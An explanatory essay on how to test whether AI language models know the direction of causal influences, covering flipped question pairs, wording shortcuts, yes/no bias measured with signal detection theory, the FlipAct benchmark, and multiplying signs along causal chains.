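The actual figure would be easy to find. In the institute's data, a flipped question has the same identifier as its partner with "-flip" added, so anyone with a model's answers can match the pairs and count a, b and s. Khanmohammadi and colleagues have released all their models' answers. If they chose their 1,000 questions at random from the 2,696 in the training set, those questions should include about 185 complete pairs.

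## Wording shortcuts that raise scores without knowledge of the relation

Counting the pairs in which a system gets both answers right, both wrong, or only one right shows how it responds to direction words, but not why. A question's wording can hint at the right answer even to someone who knows nothing about the influence, and a rule that exploits such wording is a shortcut. Flipping the question makes some shortcuts fail completely and has no effect on others.

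### Copying the direction of the source text

One easy shortcut is to choose the option worded most like the accompanying sentence. The original QuaRTz questions mostly kept the direction of their sentence, so a program using this shortcut would get about 90% of the originals right and about 10% of the flipped questions. Its item accuracy would be 50% and its pair score zero.

*QuaRTz* describes a model that behaved a bit like this. BERT-Sci, trained on general science questions, answered 76.0% of the original test questions correctly but only 33.2% of the flipped ones. The first score alone would have suggested that it had a fair grasp of direction.

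The researchers gave no pair score for BERT-Sci, but these two figures limit it to between 9.2% and 33.2%. The pair score cannot exceed the 33.2% BERT-Sci scored on the flipped questions. It would be lowest if every mistake fell in a different pair, since the 24.0% of originals and 66.8% of flipped questions that BERT-Sci missed would then account for 90.8% of the pairs. Guessing each answer separately would give 25%, so BERT-Sci may have done no better than guessing. It must have given the same answer twice in at least 42.8% of pairs.

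The researchers don't say whether BERT-Sci received the background sentence with each question. Without that sentence, the model may have been answering from memory. People probably write about heavy rain making things wet much more often than about light rain leaving them dry, so a model could learn to connect rain with wetness and overlook the word "less".

Training can also teach a model to copy. This apparently happened to the model trained on only the original questions, which did worse than chance on the flipped ones. Models trained on the full, balanced set scored about equally well on both kinds. The table gives their results, with the limits on the pair score calculated as for BERT-Sci.

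| Training | Sentence supplied | Originals | Flipped | Possible pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science questions (BERT-Sci) | Not stated | 76.0% | 33.2% | 9.2–33.2% |
| QuaRTz | Found by search | 66.3% | 62.5% | 28.8–62.5% |
| QuaRTz | The correct one | 68.1% | 67.3% | 35.4–67.3% |
| Reading exams, then QuaRTz | None | 70.4% | 67.1% | 37.5–67.1% |
| Reading exams, then QuaRTz | Found by search | 77.3% | 70.2% | 47.5–70.2% |
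| Reading exams, then QuaRTz | The correct one | 82.1% | 77.6% | 59.7–77.6% |

(The 67.1% for flipped questions in the fourth row is a score on single questions, unlike Aristo's identical pair score.)

Balanced training cut the gap from 43 points to between one and seven, but a small gap remained for the models also trained on reading exams.

If the prompt includes a sentence stating the relation, a model can answer both questions in a pair by comparing the direction word in each question with the one in the sentence. It keeps the stated outcome if the words match and reverses it if they differ. This is the correct way to use the sentence, but it works equally well when the sentence is about two invented substances. To find out whether the model already knew the relation, the tester has to leave the sentence out.

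The way older systems represented words may have made copying more likely. They gave each word a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Opposites have similar lists because they appear near many of the same words. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates this with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". If a program compared sentences using these lists, "less rain" would match the background sentence almost as well as "more rain". BERT and later models adjust each word's numbers to the sentence it appears in, and there seems to be no evidence that these models make mistakes on flipped questions because opposites have similar numbers.

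### Copying the answer to a similar question

A model can also copy from its training questions. If it has learned that the answer to one question is "no", it may answer "no" to another question that mentions the same things. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, designed a test that penalises this. One of their pairs involves umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season:

- Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No)
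- Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes)

One question from each pair was in the training set and the other was in the test set. A model that answered each test question with the answer to its paired training question would score 0%.

If every pair were like this one, a model could learn that the answer to questions phrased like the first is always "no". Wang and colleagues therefore included an equal number of pairs with the answers reversed. In one of these, typing practice does increase typing speed, and a city's budget week causes neither.

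Researchers tried several ways of training Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. The test had 1,000 questions for each of three causal patterns: one event causing two others, a chain of events, and two events causing a third.

| Causal pattern | No extra training | Trained on answers only | Trained on reasoning and answers | Reasoning gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
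| Chain | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% | 75.7% |
| Common effect | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% | 84.9% |

For the last column, the researchers first trained the model to write out its reasoning steps, then gradually stopped training it to do so, so that it would learn to reason internally.

The model seems to have scored low after answer-only training because the training taught it very little of any kind. Wang and colleagues instead blame its reliance on similar wording, but if it had relied heavily on the training partners, its scores should have fallen towards zero, and they hardly moved.

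The large gains from written reasoning could also come from remembering the reasoning for one question and using it to answer another. According to the reasoning steps for the first monsoon question, no causal path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams, and the researchers can account for the link by adjusting for the monsoon. A model that remembered this could work out the answer to the second question without any prior knowledge of monsoons.

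CausalFlip's pairs differ in which events cause which, not in whether something increases or decreases. But a tester could split pairs of questions about direction in the same way, by training a model on "more rain" and testing it on "less rain". QuaRTz keeps all questions about a sentence in the same part of the data. This prevents a model from training on the relations in the test, but it also means the test can't detect whether a model reuses the answer it learned for the flipped question.

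### Assuming that more goes with more

On QuaRTz, a model given no background sentence still scored 68.8% overall. The QuaRTz paper takes this as a sign that BERT "already 'knows' some kind of qualitative knowledge." The model may instead have favored answers in which more of one thing means more of another.

Assuming that every influence is positive would raise scores, because about 72% of the QuaRTz pairs concern positive influences. A program that could apply this assumption to every question would answer about 72% of both pairs and items correctly. Its pair score would be higher than Aristo's, and its item accuracy would be higher than the 68.8% of the model without a sentence.

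Nobody appears to have built such a program, so the 72% is only a calculation. Still, it shows that a pair score can be weak evidence that a system knows the signs, because a system that knew none of them could match Aristo by applying this rule to 90% of the pairs and guessing each question separately in the rest.

The 72% is for all of QuaRTz, and the share may be different in the test set, which is probably what Clark and colleagues used for Aristo. In the copy of the test set on Hugging Face, 26 of the first 34 questions (76%) are labeled as having a positive influence. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be from 60% to 90%.

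The labels are also less definite than the count suggests, because the sign depends on how the worker named the cause. One background sentence is about parallax, the apparent shift of a nearby object when the viewer looks from a different position. The closer a finger is to the eyes, the more it seems to shift. The labeled cause is closeness in a question about moving a finger, so the influence is positive, but it is distance in a question about a rifle scope, so the influence is negative. A system that assumed that more of the cause always means more of the effect would get the second question right if it interpreted "farther" as less closeness, and wrong if it interpreted it as more distance.

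QuaRTz considers whether the mix of signs explained the score obtained without a sentence. The scores "remained consistent" when the researchers balanced the numbers of positive and negative influences and made sure that no topic appeared in both the training and test questions. If the test had equal numbers of each sign, the more-with-more rule would score only 50%, so a stable score would be good evidence that the model was not just applying that rule.

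I would give this reply more weight if the researchers had published the balanced scores and said whether they balanced the test questions, the training questions or both. Balancing only the training questions would stop the model from learning the assumption from them, but the model could already have learned it in earlier training. The check also involved a different system from Aristo. To judge Aristo, we would still need a separate pair score for each sign.

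### Assuming that good things go together

People use a similar shortcut when they think about the economy. Leiser and Aroch (2009), in *Lay understanding of macroeconomic causation*, asked people how an increase in one economic indicator would affect another, for all combinations of 19 indicators. People with no training in economics answered most of the questions, although they rated their understanding of the concepts as medium to low. Their answers suggested that they were using what Leiser and Aroch call the "good-begets-good heuristic", which assumes that good things increase other good things and reduce bad ones, and that bad things do the opposite.

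This amounts to scoring each quantity +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, then guessing that the sign of the influence is the product of the two scores. Unemployment and inflation are both bad, so this rule predicts that more unemployment means more inflation. In practice, higher unemployment often goes with lower inflation, at least in the short run.

Flipping the question does not expose this shortcut, because a system that has the sign wrong still reverses its answer when the question is flipped. The tester needs to have people rate each quantity as good or bad, then compare the system's score on influences where the shortcut gives the right sign with its score on those where it gives the wrong one.

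Aristo's question about energy conservation can test the shortcut of choosing the pleasant option. Cheaper bus fares are good for the public and save energy, so the shortcut gives the right answer to the original question. In the flipped version, lower parking fees are the only pleasant option, but Aristo correctly chose more expensive gasoline. This one question is slight evidence that Aristo does not rely on the shortcut.

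Language models seem to make related assumptions. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, looked for published economic results on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different signs. For example, a free-market supporter might expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while an interventionist might expect employment not to fall. Four language models classified the results without seeing the true signs, and two economists each approved more than 93% of the classifications in a sample of 126.

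In 878 cases, either the interventionist or the free-market expectation matched the published result. Twenty models predicted the sign of the effect in each case. On average, they were right 70.3% of the time when the interventionist expectation was correct and 59.8% of the time when the free-market one was. Seventeen of the 20 did better in the interventionist cases.

The interventionist expectation was correct in 507 cases and the free-market one in 371, so at these rates the average model made about 150 mistakes in each group. We would expect this from a model that leaned towards the interventionist answer when unsure. Leaning that way would also raise its overall score on these questions, because the interventionist answer was correct more often.

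A preference for positive signs explains little of the difference. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for the true sign in a statistical model, the estimated advantage for interventionist cases shrank by only about a tenth. The difference ranged from 20 points in healthcare to one point in trade. The healthcare result would make sense if models classify public health programmes as good and therefore predict good results from them. But the study did not measure whether the models classified each cause and outcome as good or bad, so it is only indirect evidence for the good-begets-good shortcut.

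### Familiar wording in the answer options

A system can also favour an option because of how it is phrased. This is a particular risk with a common scoring method for multiple-choice questions, in which the tester calculates the probability a language model assigns to each option's text and counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, studied this with a method called ParaEval. They had another language model write several rewordings of every option, then scored each option by the wording to which the tested model gave the highest probability. In one science question, about speed at depth, the correct answer was "They slow down". The scores below are log probabilities, so a score closer to zero means a more probable answer.

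| Meaning | Original wording | Score | Most probable wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower (correct) | They slow down | −9.9 | Their speed decreases | −8.2 |
| Faster | They speed up | −12.5 | Their speed increases | −8.1 |

With the original wording, the model, which had about a billion parameters, gave the correct answer roughly 13 times the probability of its opposite. With the new wording, it gave the opposite a slightly higher probability and got the question wrong. Both versions have the same meaning, and both offer two opposite answers. Janeiro and colleagues conclude that the model "does not robustly distinguish the outcomes". A tester who had used only the original wording would have concluded that the model knew the direction.

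Unfamiliar wording can also hide what a model knows. In a question about mineral hardness, the same model rejected the correct option, "Talc is softer than diamonds", but chose it when it was reworded as "Diamond is harder than talc". The two sentences make the same comparison, so a model that handled comparatives well would treat them alike.

These examples come from a small model and were picked to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it affects questions about direction. But wording has a large effect in general. On the easier part of ARC, rewording only the correct answers raised this model's accuracy by about 8 points, and rewording only the wrong ones lowered it by about 12. Models with 70 to 120 billion parameters also gained 5 to 9 points when only the correct answers were reworded.

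Both questions in a QuaRTz pair can have the same options, which protects against this shortcut because a system that always picks one phrase gets exactly one of the two right. The same is true for any other cue in the options, such as length. The flipped version of Aristo's energy question lacks this protection because the researchers changed the options but not the question. Aristo might have switched its answer from bus fares to gasoline partly because "raising the cost of bus and subway fares" is an odd phrase.

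### Changing a direction word that should not matter

A system that changes its answer whenever it sees a different direction word will look responsive on flipped pairs. To catch it, a tester can add a direction word that has nothing to do with the answer. For example:

*A town gets more rain this year than last year, and its football team wins more matches. Are the pavements damper or drier than last year?*

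Changing "more rain" to "less rain" should reverse the answer. Changing "more matches" to "fewer matches" should leave it alone.

| What the system does | After "less rain" | After "fewer matches" |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the sign and applies it | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |
| Reacts to any direction word | Changes its answer | Changes its answer |
| Ignores direction words | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer |
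| Follows the rain but guesses the sign | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |

This control shows whether a system connects the direction word to the right quantity. It can't show that the system knows the sign of the relation, because the first and last rows are the same. The tester still has to check whether the answers are correct.

Some answers will change simply because models can be sensitive to almost any edit. A fair test would therefore include a third version that rewords the question without changing a direction word. If answers changed after 30% of these rewordings and 32% of the football edits, the direction word would not explain the changes.

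Reworded test questions need checking, as Hugging Face's *perturbated quartz* shows. A language model has apparently paraphrased this set of QuaRTz test questions, since some still begin with phrases such as "Here are the paraphrased versions". One original question has a blank for whether a tree with narrow leaves loses more or less water vapour. The new version fills the blank with "less", giving away the answer. Another fills in the wrong answer, stating that continents get smaller closer to the pole on a map where they get larger. A third is about which of two footballs accelerates less, but leaves out that one player kicked the first ball hard and the second softly. These errors could raise or lower a model's score regardless of how sensitive it is to wording.

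There seems to be no published test that flips an irrelevant direction word in questions about influences. Wang and colleagues ran a broader test, inserting an irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps in their training examples. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the model trained on full written reasoning and 9 points for the one trained to reason internally. But they made no controlled change of direction in the passage, and because it was in the training examples, it may have made the task harder to learn as well as distracting the model.

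The closest evidence comes from arithmetic problems. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested six models on 300 problems comparing two people's totals, such as the time or money each had spent. The models had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. The numbers determined the answer, but some versions also included a cue, such as a remark that one person often spends more.

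Cues containing "more" generally increased the number of wrong "more" answers, and cues containing "less" did the same for "less". The effect was most striking for "equal", which the models rarely answered by mistake without the cue. With it, "equal" made up as much as 94% of one model's wrong answers. Larger models were usually less affected, and letting the models reason freely in writing before they answered reduced the effect. The models tested were available in May 2025, so current ones may do better.

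Some of these mistakes may come from confusing the two people. One of the cues asks whether Person A spent more, while the answer should describe Person B. If A did spend more, a model could do the arithmetic correctly, answer "more" to the question in the cue and be marked wrong. A test could avoid this confusion by putting the extra direction word in a sentence about something else, such as the football matches.

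The models also made many mistakes when the prompt contained no cue. When "more" was the wrong answer to these questions, they chose it 26% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. These prompts had no irrelevant "more" that could explain those answers.

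## Separating a preference for one answer from sensitivity to direction

The models that answered "more" so often without any cue may have been biased toward that answer. Yes/No questions can produce a similar bias. A system that always answers Yes will do so whether the question is if more rain makes pavements damper or if it makes them drier. Like any system that always repeats its answer, it gets half the questions right but never both questions in a pair. Its scores would be the same whether it had no information about the effect of rain or had the correct direction and answered Yes anyway.

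A system that leans towards Yes is harder to diagnose than one that always answers Yes, because some of its answers depend on the question and others on the bias. The bias can also raise its score. If Yes is correct for 70% of the questions in a test, a system that always answers Yes scores 70%.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which treats a system as an observer that answers Yes whenever its evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates questions whose correct answer is Yes from those whose correct answer is No. The criterion is how much evidence the system needs before it says Yes. The standard measures are

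d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

where

- d′ ("d-prime") is the sensitivity,
- c is the criterion,
- H is the hit rate, the share of questions with the correct answer Yes that the system answers Yes,
- FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of questions with the correct answer No that the system answers Yes, and
- z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it.

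For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the system answers Yes equally often whether the correct answer is Yes or No. A negative c means the system is biased towards Yes, and a positive c means it is biased towards No.

Here are two systems on a test with equal numbers of Yes and No questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% |
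| False-alarm rate | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 | 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 |
| c | −0.64 | +0.64 |

Systems A and B have the same accuracy and the same sensitivity, but A answers Yes too readily and B answers No too readily. Most of their mistakes come from limited sensitivity. With a criterion of zero and the same d′, either system would have a hit rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, so its accuracy would rise only to 74%.

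The pair score doesn't distinguish A and B either. If each flipped pair has one Yes question and one No question, both systems get between 40% and 50% of pairs right. But when they give the same answer to both questions in a pair, A mostly answers Yes and B mostly answers No. A tester can therefore detect the lean by counting Yes–Yes and No–No pairs separately. The share of Yes–Yes pairs minus the share of No–No pairs equals H + FA − 1, which is +40 points for A and −40 points for B.

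A preference for one answer can't make d′ negative, because it raises or lowers the hit and false-alarm rates together. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of whether models recognise AI-written text, explains that sensitivity below chance means the evidence itself is in the wrong order. In a direction test, this would happen if a system had the direction of most effects backwards.

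Blind switching with random signs gives a d′ and a c of zero. But d′, like item accuracy, can't show how many signs a system has wrong, so we still need the share of pairs with both answers right and the share with both wrong.

If a system always says Yes, z is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of Yes answers and 1 to each number of questions. With this correction and 100 questions of each kind, an always-Yes system has a d′ of zero and a c of about −2.58. The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of question. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal spreads in every language model tested, so d′ can change somewhat when only the threshold has moved.

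### Yes-saying and word order in earlier models

Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult...*, gave models sentences that look alike but differ in which part is the cause. In "I was so happy that I cried", the first part causes the second, while in "I was so happy that I was freed", the second causes the first. One question was whether the first part caused the second, and another was whether the second caused the first. These questions test whether models know which part is the cause, not whether an effect is an increase or a decrease, but a habit of saying Yes distorts the results of both kinds of test in the same way.

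The table gives the share of correct answers, with the correct answer in brackets.

| Model | First causes second? "Cried" (Yes) | First causes second? "Freed" (No) | Second causes first? "Cried" (No) | Second causes first? "Freed" (Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 9% | 40% | 48% |
| Llama 2 | 94% | 47% | 71% | 82% |

These figures give Llama 2 a d′ of about 1.45 on the first question and 1.47 on the second, with criteria of about −0.80 and −0.18. Reversing the question hardly changed how well the model told the sentences apart, but it removed most of the lean towards Yes. (The calculation is approximate because it counts every wrong answer to a No question as a Yes, although the models could also answer "uncertain".)

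GPT-4's d′ was slightly below zero on both questions, so its Yes/No answers gave no sign that it could tell the two kinds of sentence apart. When it instead chose between two numbered statements of what caused what, it was right for 55% of the "cried" sentences and 79% of the "freed" ones, a d′ of about 0.9. A low d′ can therefore result from the answer format as well as from a lack of knowledge.

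A third kind of sentence had no causal link, as in "I was so certain that I saw you". Llama 2 reported a causal relationship in more than 90% of all three kinds. It was correct on 99% of the "cried" sentences but only 9% of the "certain" ones.

*BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) tested these sentences again, using models' predictions about the word "so" instead of Yes or No answers. The word is grammatically essential in "It was so big that it fell over" but optional in "I was so happy that I was freed". Several small models distinguished the types reasonably well. The distinction is evidently present in the statistics of language, but a model could learn the grammar without knowing what caused what.

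Sentence order can matter as much as the answer word. Hobbhahn, Lieberum and Seiler (2022), in *Investigating Causal Understanding in LLMs*, tested GPT-3 with pairs such as "My car got dirty. I washed the car." They asked which sentence was the cause, then swapped the sentences. They also described a blue ball hitting a red ball, which hit a green ball, and asked which ball started the chain. A model that always names the first colour gets this right only when the blue ball is mentioned first.

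Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model did worse after the swap. With examples in the same order as the question, the swap made little difference. But when the examples and the question were in opposite orders, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, and in some cases five examples lowered it more than one did. Hobbhahn and colleagues took this as preliminary evidence that GPT-3 was partly copying the pattern of the examples. The swapped ball question is also less clear than the original, because a reader who assumes the sentences are in chronological order would think the red ball moved first.

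They expected later models to overcome these problems, but stronger models still have some of them. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, found that models often inferred causes from the order of events in a story. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models which of two events came first, varying the order of the events in the story and in a list. A DeepSeek model was right about 91% to 92% of the time when at most one of these orders was misleading, but when both were, it scored 74% and GPT-6-Luna fell to 71%. A Gemini model seemed to depend on the list alone, scoring 38% or less whenever the list order was misleading. These questions are about time, but a test that always mentions the cause first could also reward models for relying on order.

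### FlipAct

In October 2026, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, introduced FlipAct, a test that measures sensitivity and criterion on questions involving physical direction. Each question describes a situation, the goal of returning it to normal, and a tool. The system has to say whether using the tool is a wise choice. The questions come from groups of four, such as this one:

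| State of the room | Humidifier (adds 2 steps of moisture) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry | Yes (+2) | No (−3) |
| Dangerously wet | No (−2) | Yes (+3) |

The numbers in brackets are evidence scores, which come from a rule based on Forbus's qualitative process theory:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δ × μ|

Here v is the state (zero is normal), δ is the tool's direction (+1 or −1), and μ is the size of its effect, from 1 to 3. The score ΔU is how much closer to normal the tool brings the state, and the correct answer is Yes when the score is above zero. For example, a very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier that brings it to zero scores 2 − 0 = +2, and a dehumidifier that brings it to −5 scores 2 − 5 = −3.

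FlipAct tests whether a system can identify which actions help, which takes more than identifying the direction of an effect. A humidifier adds moisture to any room, but it helps only if the room needs moisture. A system could correctly identify what the tool does and fail to combine this with the state of the room. Dong and colleagues mention a small model whose output stated that a fan cools people but still recommended one to a user who felt cold.

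The set has 1,880 questions about temperature, moisture, light, loose or jammed parts, seals and electric circuits. Language models classified each tool's direction and strength, and the rule then computed the answers. Every situation has equal numbers of Yes and No answers, and a simple classifier given only the words of the questions did no better than chance on new situations and tools.

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, nearly all with reasoning switched off. They fitted a curve to each model's answers:

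P(Yes) = σ(a × (ΔU − τ))

P(Yes) is the probability of answering Yes, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope a is the sensitivity. The criterion τ is the score at which the curve reaches 50%, so a positive τ means the model answers Yes less often than the rule warrants. For Llama-3.3-70B, a was 0.65 and τ was +1.29. Its fitted curve gives a 61% chance of Yes at a score of +2 and an 11% chance at −2.

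The median Yes rates of the 21 models with the most reliable criteria are less smooth than the curve suggests.

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Yes rate | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The rate jumps between −1 and 0 and is roughly flat on either side. No model was reliably more likely to say Yes at +3 than at +1, so the models responded to the sign of the evidence but hardly to its size.

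This is fairly encouraging for a test of direction, because the questions that score zero involve a tool that pushes the right way but too far, such as an ice bath for someone who is slightly hot. The correct answer under the rule is No, since the person ends up as far from normal as before. The models treated these tools much like the helpful ones, perhaps because they judged only the direction. They also had little information about size, which the questions indicate only through the choice of tool and words such as "slightly" and "dangerously".

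The models said Yes to only about half of the helpful actions. A model with the median Yes rates for helpful and harmful tools, 47% and 15%, would have a d′ of about 0.96 and a c of about +0.56. Of the 21 models, 18 had a positive τ. For nine of them, the Yes rate never reached 50% at any score, so τ is an extrapolation and its exact value means little.

Some of this caution may be reasonable. A person might know that a rivet gun tightens a loose joint and still think a bolt would be better. Qwen3.5-27B answered No to the rivet gun with reasoning off, but with reasoning on, it generated reasoning about bolts and welding and then answered Yes. Dong and colleagues did not test people, so there is no human baseline.

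Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter version to 0.58 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The criterion depended less on size. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, both the same size, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

The researchers also deliberately shifted the criterion, τ. They altered the internal activity of four models to make them readier to act, then trained each original model to imitate its altered copy. This lowered τ by 1.0 to 4.4 without significantly changing a, which supports treating the two as separate. On an outside test, though, one model's d′ rose by 0.72 while a threshold-independent measure barely changed, which is the error that unequal spreads can cause.

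### Reversed wordings

A positive τ could mean that a model needs strong evidence before it recommends a tool, or that it likes the word No. To find out which, Dong and colleagues asked 16 of the models the same questions in reverse, for example whether using the tool would be a mistake. Now No is the answer that recommends the tool. If τ_d is the model's real threshold and b is its preference for No, measured on the same scale, then

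τ with the original wording = τ_d + b

τ with the reversed wording = τ_d − b

The average of the two criteria gives τ_d, and half the difference gives b.

| Model | Original τ | Reversed τ | Threshold τ_d | Preference for No (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.4 | −2.7 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.6 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| phi-4 | +1.5 | +2.9 | +2.2 | −0.7 |

Qwen3.5-9B tended to say No whether asked if the tool was wise or unwise, so nearly all of its apparent caution was a preference for No. The same was true of two other Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B. The other 12 models remained cautious after correcting for this preference, although some answered the reversed question too erratically for a good estimate. Phi-4 leaned slightly towards Yes.

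The control can also overturn a conclusion about which word models prefer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts and concluded that they favour "no" in English, whether it means agreeing or disagreeing. Two of the wordings were opposites, such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A system with a settled opinion says "no" to exactly one of them, so over the 3,394 English questions it would say "no" 3,394 times across the two wordings.

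Braun's published counts give 3,453 No answers for GPT-4o, almost exactly that number. The other four models answered No only 2,374 to 2,712 times, so they leaned towards Yes across the two wordings. The conclusion about "no" seems to come from comparing how often models answered No to the "disagree" question with how often they chose the wrong option in the neutral version. The wordings did make the models reject the stated claim more often than they did when choosing between two neutral options.

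Other studies find that the preferred word varies. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards No on Yes/No questions, with less bias in larger models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds strong leans in both directions, depending on the model. It therefore reports accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is Yes and those whose correct answer is No, and uses the lower figure. For systems A and B above, that would be 50% instead of 70%.

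A tester can't measure a model's bias toward one answer on a single test and apply the same correction everywhere. Models' criteria on FlipAct were almost uncorrelated with their criteria on three of four other tests. Instructions also affect this kind of bias. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that changing a model's general instructions affected how readily it refused requests more than how well it distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones.

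### What a reversed question still mixes together

Preferences for Yes or No have become rare in some models when the facts are clear. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. They counted the pairs in which a model did much worse on one question and its errors matched its general lean towards Yes or No on that topic. The share of such pairs ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short period of reasoning.

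Written reasoning did not always prevent contradictory answers. When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered No and correctly gave the reason that they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, the reason it gave was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

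Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on moral dilemmas and found much larger preferences for one answer. The difference makes sense, because such a preference has the most influence when the evidence is weak or balanced. It would probably matter little for a question about rain and pavements, and more for one about a disputed economic effect.

Huang also showed that reversing the question is an incomplete control. If the prompt ends "Answer Yes or No", a system could answer Yes because it tends to produce that word, because it tends to choose the first option, or because it endorses the claim. To separate these, Huang reversed the verb ("approve" or "oppose"), swapped the order of the options, and in some versions replaced Yes and No with the letters A and B, varying which letter stood for which answer.

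On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an overall lean of −0.91 towards No, with −0.70 coming from the word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had an overall lean of −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary reversed-question test. But when the answers were labelled with neutral letters, it had a pull of +0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the claim. FlipAct's reversed wordings can't separate a preference for the word No from a preference for rejecting whatever the question proposes, so the Qwen3.5 models' preference for No could be either.

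One remedy is to remove the fixed answers. Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had a second model record it. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. A direction test could likewise ask what happens to pavements when it rains more and record whether the answer is damper, drier or neither.

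## Chains of influences and the answer "no effect"

Letting a system answer "neither" also lets us test whether it knows that an influence exists at all. If a system is asked whether more wildfires lead to more or less erosion of a beach by the ocean, and has to choose "more" or "less", it can't show that it knows wildfires are irrelevant. Its answers about real influences are also harder to interpret. If it answers that bigger waves cause more erosion, it may know that waves wear away rock, or it may treat any two things in a question as connected and guess the direction of the effect.

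With "no effect" as a third option, the wildfire question becomes a control. Replacing "more wildfires" with "fewer wildfires" should not change the answer, while replacing "bigger waves" with "smaller waves" should reverse it. The table gives the expected share of pairs with both answers right.

| Behaviour | Pairs with a real effect | Pairs with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knows which influences exist and their signs | 100% | 100% |
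| Switches blindly between "more" and "less" | 50% | 0% |
| Always answers "no effect" | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses each question separately | 11% | 11% |

Language models may need this control because they tend to report influences where there are none. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave models data in which a possible cause made no difference to an outcome. None of them consistently reported that there was no causal link, and they were no less likely to report one when the variables were invented. The models tested were older ones, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, so newer models may do better.

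### Multiplying signs along a chain

Many influences work through intermediate steps. For example, cloud affects the amount of sugar in a plant through three links:

- More cloud means less sunlight on the leaves (−1).
- More sunlight means more photosynthesis (+1).
- More photosynthesis means more sugar (+1).

The sign of the whole chain is the product of the signs of its links, −1 × +1 × +1 = −1. The one-step rule then applies. More cloud gives −1 × +1 = −1, so the plant has less sugar. Flipping the cause to less cloud gives −1 × −1 = +1, so it has more sugar. The flip reverses the direction in which every quantity in the chain changes, but it doesn't change the sign of any link.

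If the question is instead about how long the plant takes to grow, the chain has a fourth link, in which more sugar means a shorter growing time. That link is also negative, so the product becomes +1, and more cloud means a longer growing time.

Renooij and van der Gaag (2013), in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, set out this arithmetic for networks of probable causes. A link with no influence counts as 0, and 0 times anything is 0, so a chain containing such a link has no effect. When two chains have opposite signs, the result is "impossible to tell" rather than "no effect". In their example, antibiotics cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, so the first chain is negative. Antibiotics also disturb gut bacteria, which can cause diarrhoea too, so the second chain is positive.

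Renooij and van der Gaag resolve such conflicts by marking links as strong or weak. In their invented figures, a strong link changes a probability by at least 0.30 and a weak link by at most 0.30. Two strong links in a row therefore have an effect of at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and two weak ones at most 0.09. Both links through typhoid are strong and both links through the gut bacteria are weak, so on balance antibiotics reduce diarrhoea.

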